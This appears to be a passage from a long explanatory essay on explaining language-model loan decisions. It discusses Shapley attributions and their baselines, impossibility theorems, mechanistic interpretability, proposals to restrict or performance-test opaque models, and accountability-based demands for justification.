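The shares add up to −0.40, the full drop from 0.50 to 0.10, and the job gap appears to be the bigger problem. But on their own, the two facts lower the probability by 0.10 and 0.15, a total of 0.25. The other 0.15 arises only because both apply to her, and the formula splits it equally between them. An applicant who sees only the two shares would not learn that the combination caused much of the drop.

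The result also depends on the baseline, which is whatever replaces a fact hidden from the model. The figures above came from leaving the facts out. Suppose the lender instead replaces them with those of a well-paid applicant who has never been out of work. The probability might then be 0.90 with neither unfavourable fact, 0.45 with only the low income, 0.70 with only the job gap and still 0.10 with both. The low income's share is now −0.525, the average of −0.45 and −0.60, and the job gap's share is −0.275, the average of −0.20 and −0.35. The low income has become the main reason for the refusal, although the model and the applicant are the same.

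Neither baseline is wrong. The first compares her with someone the lender knows less about, and the second with a very strong candidate. According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally shift the attribution. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in missing values: drawing them at random, drawing values that fit the facts the program has kept, or following a model of which facts cause which.

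*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found that versions of the Shapley value give such different results that the claim of uniqueness is meaningless. Some versions even attribute part of a model's output to a feature the model never uses. A lender using one of these might tell the applicant that her postcode counted against her when the model had ignored it.

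Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, showed that a model's most important feature can also change depending on whether the analyst explains a probability, its log-odds or the final decision. In the first version of the example, suppose the lender approves anyone with a probability of at least 0.38. The applicant would then be approved with the low income alone, but refused with the job gap whether or not her income was low. For the decision, the job gap therefore has a share of −1 and the low income has a share of zero.

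With a real file, the lender must also choose whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole document. Twenty features make more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample. Removing a sentence from a letter may also leave text that no applicant would write.

### What attributions cannot guarantee

Suppose the applicant learns that her income had a share of −0.175 and concludes that earning a little more would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether people can safely draw conclusions like this. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

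- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the share that it would get if considered alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does another popular method called Integrated Gradients. For any such method, and any rule for drawing a conclusion from its shares, the theorem states that

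$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Suppose the rule is meant to detect models for which a higher income would hurt her. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule flags such a model, and specificity is the probability that it does not flag a model for which a higher income would help. Both figures refer to the worst case among the models under consideration. No rule based on the shares can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which scores one half on each measure and so already reaches the limit.

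The cause is that the applicant wants to know how changes near her own income would affect her chance of approval, while the shares also depend on a baseline that may be far away. Suppose income is the only feature. The probability of approval is 0.10 at her income of €24,000 and 0.50 at a baseline of €40,000, so her income has a share of −0.40. The probability might rise steadily between these two points, or it might first fall to 0.05 at €26,000. The share is the same in both cases, but in the second a raise to €26,000 would halve her chance of approval. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible class of models, such as ordinary neural networks, contains a model for any combination of share and behaviour near the applicant.

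To test whether SHAP also fails on models less contrived than this worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tables, including one of credit applications, and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained sometimes did much better on the tables, but not on the images. The experiments used small networks rather than language models, so they do not measure how well SHAP would do on loan files, but the results mean that a lender should test SHAP on its own task before relying on it.

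The same paper offers some support for the case for explanation, because it recommends running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. In one example, about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features of a model whose output cannot change too abruptly. The test detects more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in a feature moves the output by more than 1%, and it raises no false alarms. A lender could run this test on a sample of files, though probably not on every refusal, and random sampling in a language model's output would require more runs. The impossibility result is thus a problem for some attribution methods, but it favours the kind of direct testing that counterfactual explanations use.

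*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are closely correlated. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which means that several models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. For example, income and savings tend to go together. If the provider replaces the model with an equally accurate one, the main reason for a refusal may change from income to savings, even though each ranking is accurate for its own model.

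### A ranking against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues compared ten explanation methods with what they take the AI Act to require. For Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation of an individual decision, they wanted explanations to be faithful (including all relevant features and no irrelevant ones), robust (unaltered by small irrelevant changes) and sparse (short). They marked each method from 1 to 5 on each quality, then rescaled the marks and averaged them. The table shows five of the ten methods. The figures for DiCE and LIME are calculated from Sovrano and colleagues' marks and formula.

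| Method | What it produces | Faithful | Robust | Sparse | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share for each feature | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted around one case | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

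This suggests that the lender should calculate Shapley shares first and then present the result as a few rules or counterfactuals, roughly as Sovrano and colleagues recommend. They also found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the ranking.

The scores look more precise than they are. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for first estimates, then revised every one using the published research. They describe the scores as meaningful only for comparing the methods in the set, not as proof of compliance. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with the results of Bilodeau and colleagues. That score applies to exact Shapley values, which can usually only be estimated for a long text. The study also tested none of the methods on a language model. It helps a lender decide which method to try first, but a supervisor could not accept a score of 0.80 as evidence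 that an explanation is true.

### Looking inside the model

Counterfactuals and attributions treat the model as a black box. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish such methods, which explain individual outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the model computes them. Mechanistic work could in principle establish what black-box methods can only infer.

The numbers inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually helps represent many unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second network to represent the same information with a much larger set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to references to Texas and another to descriptions of insecure work.

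Ameisen and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, used such features to trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. The method has five main steps:

1. The researchers train a "cross-layer transcoder", a network made of learned features, to imitate the parts of the model that process each token separately. The model with these parts swapped out is the replacement model.
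2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
3. With the patterns fixed, features affect one another in a linear way, so the researchers can calculate the direct effect of each token, feature and error term on every later feature and on the output.
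4. They remove the weak connections and draw the rest as an attribution graph.
5. They switch individual features on or off in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas activating before the model produced "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence about what produced an answer than the model's own account would be.

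Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even their successful cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the method, reports that the largest replacement model matched the original model's most likely next token for only 50% of prompts. Most of the prompts were also very short. Anthropic estimated at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while a loan file with three months of bank statements contains thousands of words.

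The fixed attention patterns are a particular drawback in the loan case, because a graph could show what the model did with the applicant's letter but not why it drew on the letter more than on her bank statements. Researchers have made progress on this. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, presents a method for identifying the signals behind each attention pattern from a single run, without a replacement model.

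More people can now use these tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws the graphs for some open-weight models, although the company says the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research.

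### Concepts that a model is ready to name

The most prominent result of 2026 so far concerns concepts that a model has available but has not written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures the average effect of an internal pattern on the model's later output across many contexts, and so identifies which concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

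Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. The paper's title compares the J-space with the global workspace, which in one neuroscience theory makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate reasoning.

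Others have already scrutinised the work. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), exchanged several rounds of comments with Lindsey before publication, and the team changed its report partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the result does not settle whether Claude has subjective experiences, a question that matters little for lending.

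A lender would care more about whether the lens can reveal a consideration that the model's stated reasons omit. Suppose the applicant writes that she changed jobs to be closer to a hospital, and the concept of illness becomes active as the model reads this. The provider would then have good reason to test whether illness affects the model's recommendations. The activity alone would not prove that it does, because a model can represent a fact without acting on it. If a concept did not appear, that would be even weaker evidence that it had no effect. According to Anthropic, most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, so a habit of marking down clumsily written letters might never appear there.

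### What a regulator could learn, and what the applicant could not

A financial supervisor can already get useful answers from these methods, because it mostly asks about the system rather than about one person. It could have the lender take 1,000 old files, change only the employer's name and count how many recommendations change. If far more change than when the lender runs the same files twice, the name matters, whatever the model was instructed to do. Shapley shares could help the supervisor decide what to test. If the letters regularly receive large shares, it should test them first. For an open-weight model, the supervisor's experts could also search for a feature related to illness or ethnicity, alter it and see whether recommendations change. For a closed model, they would need the provider's help. A positive result would be informative, but a negative one could just mean that the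 tools had missed something.

The applicant wants to know why the model recommended refusal in her case. The counterfactual test can show that €3,000 less debt would have raised her chances from 20% to 70%. But more time in her job might have raised them just as much, and the test does not establish that either was the real reason. Shapley shares would rank the two, but the order might change with the baseline. An attribution graph might come closest to answering her question, but nobody can currently produce a reliable one for a file as long as hers. The lender also can't promise that paying off €3,000 will get her the loan next year, since it may be using another model by then.

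Supporters of the view can fairly reply that the counterfactual is a good explanation. It is true of the model that assessed the applicant, an outsider with access to the model can check it, and she can act on it. A human loan officer who refused her could offer an opinion about his reasons, but he could not rerun his decision 100 times with a smaller debt.

This reply works better for some legal duties than for others. A well-run test can support the claim that her debts contributed to the refusal, and a lender needs that kind of evidence before it lists debts on a US adverse-action notice. But the notice must contain the principal reasons, and the lender can compare only the reasons it thought to test. If an odd phrase in her letter mattered more than her debts, the notice could omit the most important reason even if everything on it were true.

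## Two views that do without explaining the model: restrict its use, or rely on tested performance

A lender that can't be sure of the main reason for a refusal can instead keep language models out of such decisions, or argue that the reason doesn't matter as long as the model's recommendations turn out well. Supporters of both positions accept that nobody can currently explain a language model well enough to satisfy the stricter readings of law and ethics. *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote's paper on machine learning in healthcare, describes two similar alternatives to the mainstream effort to explain opaque models. One is interpretability by design, which means building models that people can understand. The other is reliabilism, the view that people may trust a method because it usually gives correct results.

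### Models that people can read

The best-known case for restriction, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), urged organisations to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions rather than explain black boxes after the fact. An interpretable model has a restricted form that lets people follow it without a separate explanation. It might use only a few inputs, add up separate effects, or never let a higher income lower the score. Examples include points-based scorecards and short lists of if-then rules.

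Rudin objects to explaining black boxes mainly because the explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If a second, simpler model reproduced everything the black box computes, an organisation could use the simpler model instead. A second model that agrees with the black box 90% of the time gives a wrong account of one decision in ten, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether hers is wrong.

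A second model that predicts the original model's outputs well may still use different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and parole boards use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this conclusion does not follow, because COMPAS seems to combine its inputs in a way that ProPublica's model could not reproduce, and race is correlated with age and criminal history. She would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

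A lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it fits a small decision tree to 10,000 of its language model's recommendations and finds that debt predicts refusals. The language model may have been reacting to something that often accompanies debt, such as an apologetic tone in the letter. Running the same file through the language model again with a lower debt figure avoids this problem, because it tests the language model itself. Rudin's objection is therefore weaker against counterfactual tests than against methods such as LIME, which fit a simple model around one case.

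Rudin calls it a myth that complex models are more accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, though many people put up with these problems because they believe it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, and the most accurate models they eventually found used few inputs.

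COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest equally well. The long form also makes typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Credit data look much more like this than like photographs or speech. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites a 2018 competition on predicting credit risk in which a simple algorithm did as well as a more complicated one. Rudin had also worked on financial risk and had not yet found a high-stakes use that required a complete black box, though she allowed that one might exist.

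But the lender bought the language model to help with bank statements and letters, which Rudin's claim about structured data does not cover. The lender could still follow her advice by using the model only to fill in a few fields, such as monthly repayments, missed payments and months in the job. A scorecard would then make the recommendation, and the applicant could see the fields and their points. If the model recorded a €40 repayment as €400, the applicant would probably notice. But facts in her letter that do not fit a field could not help her.

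### What changed with general-purpose models

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, apply the case for restriction to language models. Their paper, a July 2026 preprint about policing, has not yet been peer reviewed. They argue that people could check earlier AI systems largely because developers could not build them without defining a single task, collecting labelled examples and measuring errors. A police force can give a language model a new task by writing a prompt, without anyone doing this work.

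| | Narrow system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Developers decide in advance what counts as correct, so they can count errors | Open-ended prose has no agreed standard, and a summary can mislead even if each sentence is true |
| Bias | Analysts can compare error rates between groups and change the training data | Bias may lie in the wording, for example if the model calls one group "aggressive" and another "distressed" |
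| Explainability | Analysts can vary known inputs, or developers can choose a readable model | A customer who rents the model can't inspect it, but receives fluent reasons for every output |
| Accountability | A score leaves a clear point at which a person takes over | The model does the analysis itself, and the person is left to review persuasive prose |

Two studies they cite illustrate the problem. Bai and colleagues found in 2025 that language models could pass standard tests for explicit bias and still associate race with criminality and weapons in indirect tests. In experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, Hackenburg and colleagues found that techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

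Relins and Birks are also sceptical of human review, the safeguard that police guidance recommends most often. An officer can compare a risk score with facts that the software never had, but can find out what a summary of a long case file omits only by reading the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. The loan officer is in a similar position if the model has read three months of bank statements for her.

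They make four recommendations for policing:

1. Official guidance should separate narrow from general-purpose AI. A system counts as general-purpose if a general-purpose model performs any step in it.
2. Police should prefer a narrow tool wherever they can build one, and record why if they can't.
3. They should pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have methods and findings that describe how the models behave in each policing context.
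4. An independent national body should decide when the evidence is sufficient, publish its methods, require new tests when a model changes and have the power to suspend its use.

The argument fits police summaries better than loan recommendations. The lender can restrict the output to "approve" or "refuse" and will eventually learn which borrowers repay, so it can count at least some errors and compare them between groups, as with a narrow system. The first recommendation also looks too broad for lending. A system that uses a language model only to copy repayments from bank statements would count as general-purpose, although each figure is either right or wrong and staff can check a sample.

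The proposed pause also contains a tension, because Relins and Birks trace the failures to the technology's architecture but call the evidence needed to end the pause "a concrete and achievable standard". If researchers can work out what a good police summary contains and measure how often a model produces one, then accuracy can be measured, though with difficulty. Otherwise, the pause becomes a ban. The paper gives no error rate or similar threshold, so the national body would have to set one.

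### What a restriction would cost

Relins and Birks do not want to reject general-purpose AI outright, and they accept that it could save police a great deal of time and help them find patterns they now miss. A critic of the pause would add that people still have to do the work in the meantime, and their judgements may also be poor and poorly explained.

The philosopher Alex John London makes this point about medicine in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that professionals routinely overestimate their own ability at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate actuarial methods, which often do better. Keeping such methods out of hospitals therefore harms patients too, although nobody can identify which ones.

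The applicant could be among the people a restriction hurts. A scorecard deducts points for having been in a job only five months, whatever the reason. A language model might take into account her letter, which explains that she left a temporary post for a permanent one. Without the model, her chances depend on whether a busy loan officer reads the letter carefully.

This is a fair objection to a blanket ban, but London's evidence does not show that lenders need language models. Actuarial methods are typically simple statistical formulas, much closer to Rudin's scorecards than to language models. The lender could beat its officers' unaided judgement with a model that everyone can read.

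### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The strongest case for relying on performance also comes from London, who argued in 2019 that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting an explanation too much. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

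London concluded that careful testing matters more than explanation when knowledge of causes is this incomplete. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". A hospital that chooses a less accurate diagnostic model because doctors can understand it will miss diseases that a more accurate one would have found.

*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) disputes this view but describes a more careful version of it by Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma. They hold that people may rely on an opaque system only if it tests well, its developers specified, built and maintained it by sound methods, and its output is a reasonable indicator for the decision at hand. A program that predicted criminality from faces would fail even if it did well on a test set, because experts have good grounds to reject a connection between the two.

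A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia is a well-known example of why the choice of test matters. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The records supported this, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Researchers who knew of this pattern preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

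A supporter of tested performance can reply that the hospital needed a different test. The network predicted who would die under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know who needed that care. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice would have exposed the problem. It would also have harmed patients, whereas someone reading a simple model could find the same fault without that harm.

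A language model used for lending also differs from a medicine because its provider may replace it, while a pill stays the same. Relins and Birks point out that approving one version gives a regulator no information about the next. A lender that relies on tested performance would have to repeat its tests after every update, and would need a contract that requires the provider to announce updates.

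### What interpretability is supposed to achieve

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is an important black box problem. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. According to Buijsman, she considers three purposes interpretability might serve and finds another way to achieve each of them.

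The first purpose is to justify believing the output, and she thinks a reliable method is enough for that. The lender could tell its supervisor that it believes the recommendations because they have proved accurate. Their accuracy supports a belief about whether an applicant is likely to repay, but the lender's policy or the law may still forbid it to act on the factor that produced the prediction.

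Another purpose is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan says that analysts can do this by comparing outcomes between groups and correcting the model, without understanding its internal computation. That works for groups that the analysts have thought to compare and have data on. The lender could find that it refuses more women than men with similar finances. It would be much less likely to notice that the model marks down anyone whose letter mentions a hospital, since nobody records such people as a group.

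The last is to reconcile human judgement with the model's when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the model considered is enough. But if the loan officer wants to approve an applicant and the model recommends refusal, she cannot tell from a list that includes "letter" whether the recommendation was based on something she missed or on bad grammar. Rudin makes a similar point about images. A heat map that highlights a dog does not explain why a classifier chose the label "Siberian husky", since the map for "transverse flute" looks almost the same.

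### Decisions that need reasons, whoever makes them

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, also rejects a general demand for explicable AI. He says the demand applies to decisions rather than to the people or machines that make them, and his objection does not rest on accuracy always being enough. He would expect his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she started dancing. Similarly, people need no explanation from software that flags a card payment as possibly fraudulent.

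Robbins would judge many medical tools by results alone. One program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He thinks it can't cause harm, because if it misses a case the operator is no worse off than without it. That is too optimistic, as he partly acknowledges in a footnote. Operators might come to assume that no alert means no cardiac arrest, and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

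A loan refusal is one of his examples of a decision that does require reasons. He concludes that lenders should not leave such decisions to opaque machine learning, so he agrees with Rudin in this case. He also thinks that better explanations would not help, because of what he calls a catch-22. Someone must judge whether the software's reasons are acceptable, but a lender that already knows which reasons are acceptable can write them into ordinary software and does not need machine learning.

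The catch is less serious than it looks. The lender may know that debt and job history are acceptable grounds without knowing how much weight each deserves. A program can learn those weights from past loans and still produce a scorecard that anyone can read. People can also recognise a good reason that they would not have listed in advance. A loan officer who reads that an applicant moved from a temporary to a permanent job will see that this counts in the applicant's favour, even if the lender has no rule about it.

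### An accurate model can still produce bad decisions

Buijsman's first reply to the performance view accepts accuracy as the standard but applies it to the final decision, because high-stakes systems usually advise a person. He cites an experiment in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's answer differed. In another experiment, recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than recruiters with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

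In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) therefore reverse London's charge, arguing that insisting on a more accurate black box could be the lethal prejudice, since an understandable model may lead to better health if doctors and patients handle it better. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes supports an opaque system if it leads to better results overall, even after accounting for misuse.

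His other objection, which is about procedural justice, would remain. Procedural justice concerns how an organisation reaches a decision, as well as whether the decision is right. A court that convicted only guilty people but never let defendants speak would still wrong them. Buijsman draws on several philosophers who apply this idea to AI. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to represent their own interests, both when planning an application and when challenging a mistake. Seth Lazar argues that those who use AI to exercise power over others owe explanations as a condition of legitimacy.

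Publishing the system's purpose and error rates would answer part of this by helping applicants object to the system as a whole. But an applicant who wants to dispute her own rejection needs to know the reasoning behind it. She may agree with the lender about every fact and still think the lender gave one of them too much weight.

Buijsman looks for arrangements in which people can explain a decision without referring to the model, rather than concluding that lenders must explain the model. In his example, a health insurer lets software pay straightforward claims automatically. An employee examines every other claim without AI, so whoever rejects a claim has their own reasons for doing so and can discuss the decision with the customer.

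The lender could copy this by approving loans automatically and sending all other files to officers who never see a recommendation. Two differences weaken the comparison. A customer has no reason to dispute an insurance payment, but an automatic loan can harm a borrower who can't afford it. The software would also still affect who is refused. Suppose it approves 80% of applicants from one district and 50% of equally creditworthy applicants from another, and the officers approve 60% of the files they receive from each. The overall approval rates are then 92% and 80%. The officers may have good reasons for every refusal, but they can't explain why the software sent them 50% of applicants from the second district and only 20% from the first.

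### Whether people meet the same standard

All of this assumes that people can give reasons of the required kind. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, where they review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems of its own. They worry that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. In an article for the British Psychological Society, Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

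Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises before rejecting it:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Even if the first premise is true, the second does not follow. If loan officers and language models both give unreliable reasons, the applicant can reasonably want better explanations from both. The comparison still matters when the lender must choose between them, because showing that the model is opaque is not enough to justify using officers instead.

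Jonathan Adams, who defends explicability as a principle of medical ethics, disputes the first premise. He accepts that doctors often can't report what led them to a decision, but argues that others can look for the reasons in the doctors' training, professional norms and institutions. An AI model's output, in his view, has no such dependable connection to standards that people have examined and adopted. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be the lending manual, the training course and the habits of the branch.

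This is a real difference, but it explains typical decisions better than unusual ones. If an officer refused the applicant because she reminded him of a former customer, he could still cite a respectable reason from the manual that had nothing to do with his decision. Adams also says that, under any plausible moral theory, it is reckless for professionals to use tools they know they can't understand. Aspirin, which doctors prescribed long before anyone knew how it worked, is a counterexample unless understanding a tool includes knowing from trials what it does.

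In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, identifying two kinds of situations in which algorithms should have to meet stricter demands than people. In the loan case, one possible reason for stricter demands is scale. A loan officer's odd prejudice affects only the applicants he handles, but a language model's odd reaction to a phrase affects every application that contains it. Several lenders may rent the same model, so a refused applicant may face the same reaction at other lenders.

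### What the lender would have to measure

To justify restricting the language model on performance grounds, supporters would need to show that a readable model does about as well on the lender's own applicants, including those with unusual letters. Supporters of relying on tested performance would need to show that the language model does clearly better, and that it still does when officers act on its advice.

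Past loans can't settle this, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A drug trial avoids the equivalent problem by deciding at random who gets the treatment. To do the same, the lender would have to grant some loans that the model recommends refusing.

Suppose the model would refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the lender gives loans to 100 of those 300 at random. Twelve default. If the lender earns €1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses €10,000 on each default, it loses €32,000 overall. The model's refusals therefore seem to save the lender money, although 88 of the 100 borrowers repaid. Even this is uncertain, because the lender breaks even at a default rate of about 9%, and 12 defaults in 100 loans are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%. Comparing the model with a scorecard would require a much larger sample, which would leave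 more borrowers with debts they can't pay.

A large trial could show that the lender does well to refuse people the model rates as poorly as the applicant. But she could not learn from it whether the model misread her bank statements, or whether she is one of the 88. People who argue from procedural justice think she is owed reasons in either case. Their argument doesn't depend on reasons improving the average decision. But they want her to be able to use the reasons to correct mistakes, so they need evidence that the reasons she gets are true and that she can use them this way.

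## The view that people must justify the decision, whatever the model can show

Suppose the lender could tell the applicant, with complete certainty, "The model gave heavy weight to your five months in the job." She would know what produced the recommendation, but not whether five months in a job is a good reason to refuse anyone a loan. She would also need a justification, such as "Our rules allow us to refuse people with less than six months in their job, and these are our reasons." A language model can generate the same statement, but only the lender can stand by it, because the lender makes the rules, can change them and has to answer for them to supervisors and to courts, which can fine the lender but not the model.

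Several lawyers and philosophers think the lender owes her this justification whether or not anyone can explain the model. One practical advantage is that she can argue with it. Suppose the lender defends its rule by showing that 36 of 300 past borrowers with less than six months in their job defaulted. With the same €1,000 profit on a repaid loan and €10,000 loss on a default as before, it lost €96,000 on those loans. The applicant could then ask about borrowers who, like her, had left a temporary job for a permanent one. If there were 100 of them and only 6 defaulted, the lender made €34,000 on them, so its reason for the rule does not apply to her. Knowing how heavily the model weighed her job history would not have given her this argument.

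### What a perfect explanation would leave out

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) is about European institutions, but its definition of accountability also fits a lender. Accountability is defined as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a person, such as a journalist, or a body, such as a court or parliament. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens divides this definition into seven elements. The table shows what would be missing if the lender gave the applicant a complete and faithful explanation of the model's output and did nothing else.

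| Element | In the loan case | With a perfect technical explanation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and forum | The lender answers to the applicant, a court or the financial supervisor | Missing, because handing over information does not give anyone the role of a forum |
| Obligation | The lender has to come forward | Missing, because the lender could stop explaining whenever it liked |
| Explanation and justification | The lender says why it refused her and why it was entitled to | Half present, because she learns what produced the output but not why the lender may act on it |
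| Conduct | The lender chose the model, wrote its instructions and followed its recommendation | Mostly missing, because the explanation covers the model's output and not these choices |
| Questions | She asks why the limit is six months and not three | Missing, although she could ask better questions |
| Judgement | The forum finds the refusal proper or improper | Missing |
| Consequences | The lender reverses the refusal, pays compensation or faces a fine | Missing |

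Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish anyone, yet they often obtain redress. Similarly, the applicant can question the lender and reject its answer, but she needs a court, a supervisor or perhaps a newspaper for the lender to face consequences. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from consultation. Consulting borrowers in advance may improve the lender's rules, but accountability concerns what the lender has already done.

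Explanation is still useful, because a forum that does not know what happened will find it hard to judge whether the decision was right. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, whose description of accountability begins with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

### Judges, expert witnesses and lenders

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that credit applicants need "justifiable" rather than merely explainable AI. He uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons for accepting it). A judge may reach a verdict partly through intuition or prejudice, but she has to justify it by setting out the facts, applying the law to them and connecting the two by argument.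 Nobody expects her to provide a record of her neurons firing. Górski thinks explainable AI often gives applicants something closer to that record than to a justification.

He also compares a credit score to expert testimony. Polish judges call experts when a case requires specialist knowledge and rarely depart from their opinions, but a judge cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Similarly, a lender that consults a scoring system should still give its own reasons, citing the facts of the case and the applicable legal and contractual provisions. One such provision is Article 18(3) of the consumer credit directive, which limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances and economic circumstances. Her job history arguably qualifies, but the clumsy grammar in her letter hardly does.

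Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they formally satisfy the law but give the applicant nothing she can use. In earlier studies, he and his colleagues showed lawyers texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced its classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of them, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they usually worked with.

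These findings show only that some explanations suit developers better than lawyers, and Górski needs a stronger claim. "You would probably have got the loan with €3,000 less debt" is also a technical explanation, and anyone can understand it. His comparison with judges is the better argument because it applies however clear the explanation is. Even a perfectly clear account of what caused a judge to reach her verdict would not show that the verdict was lawful.

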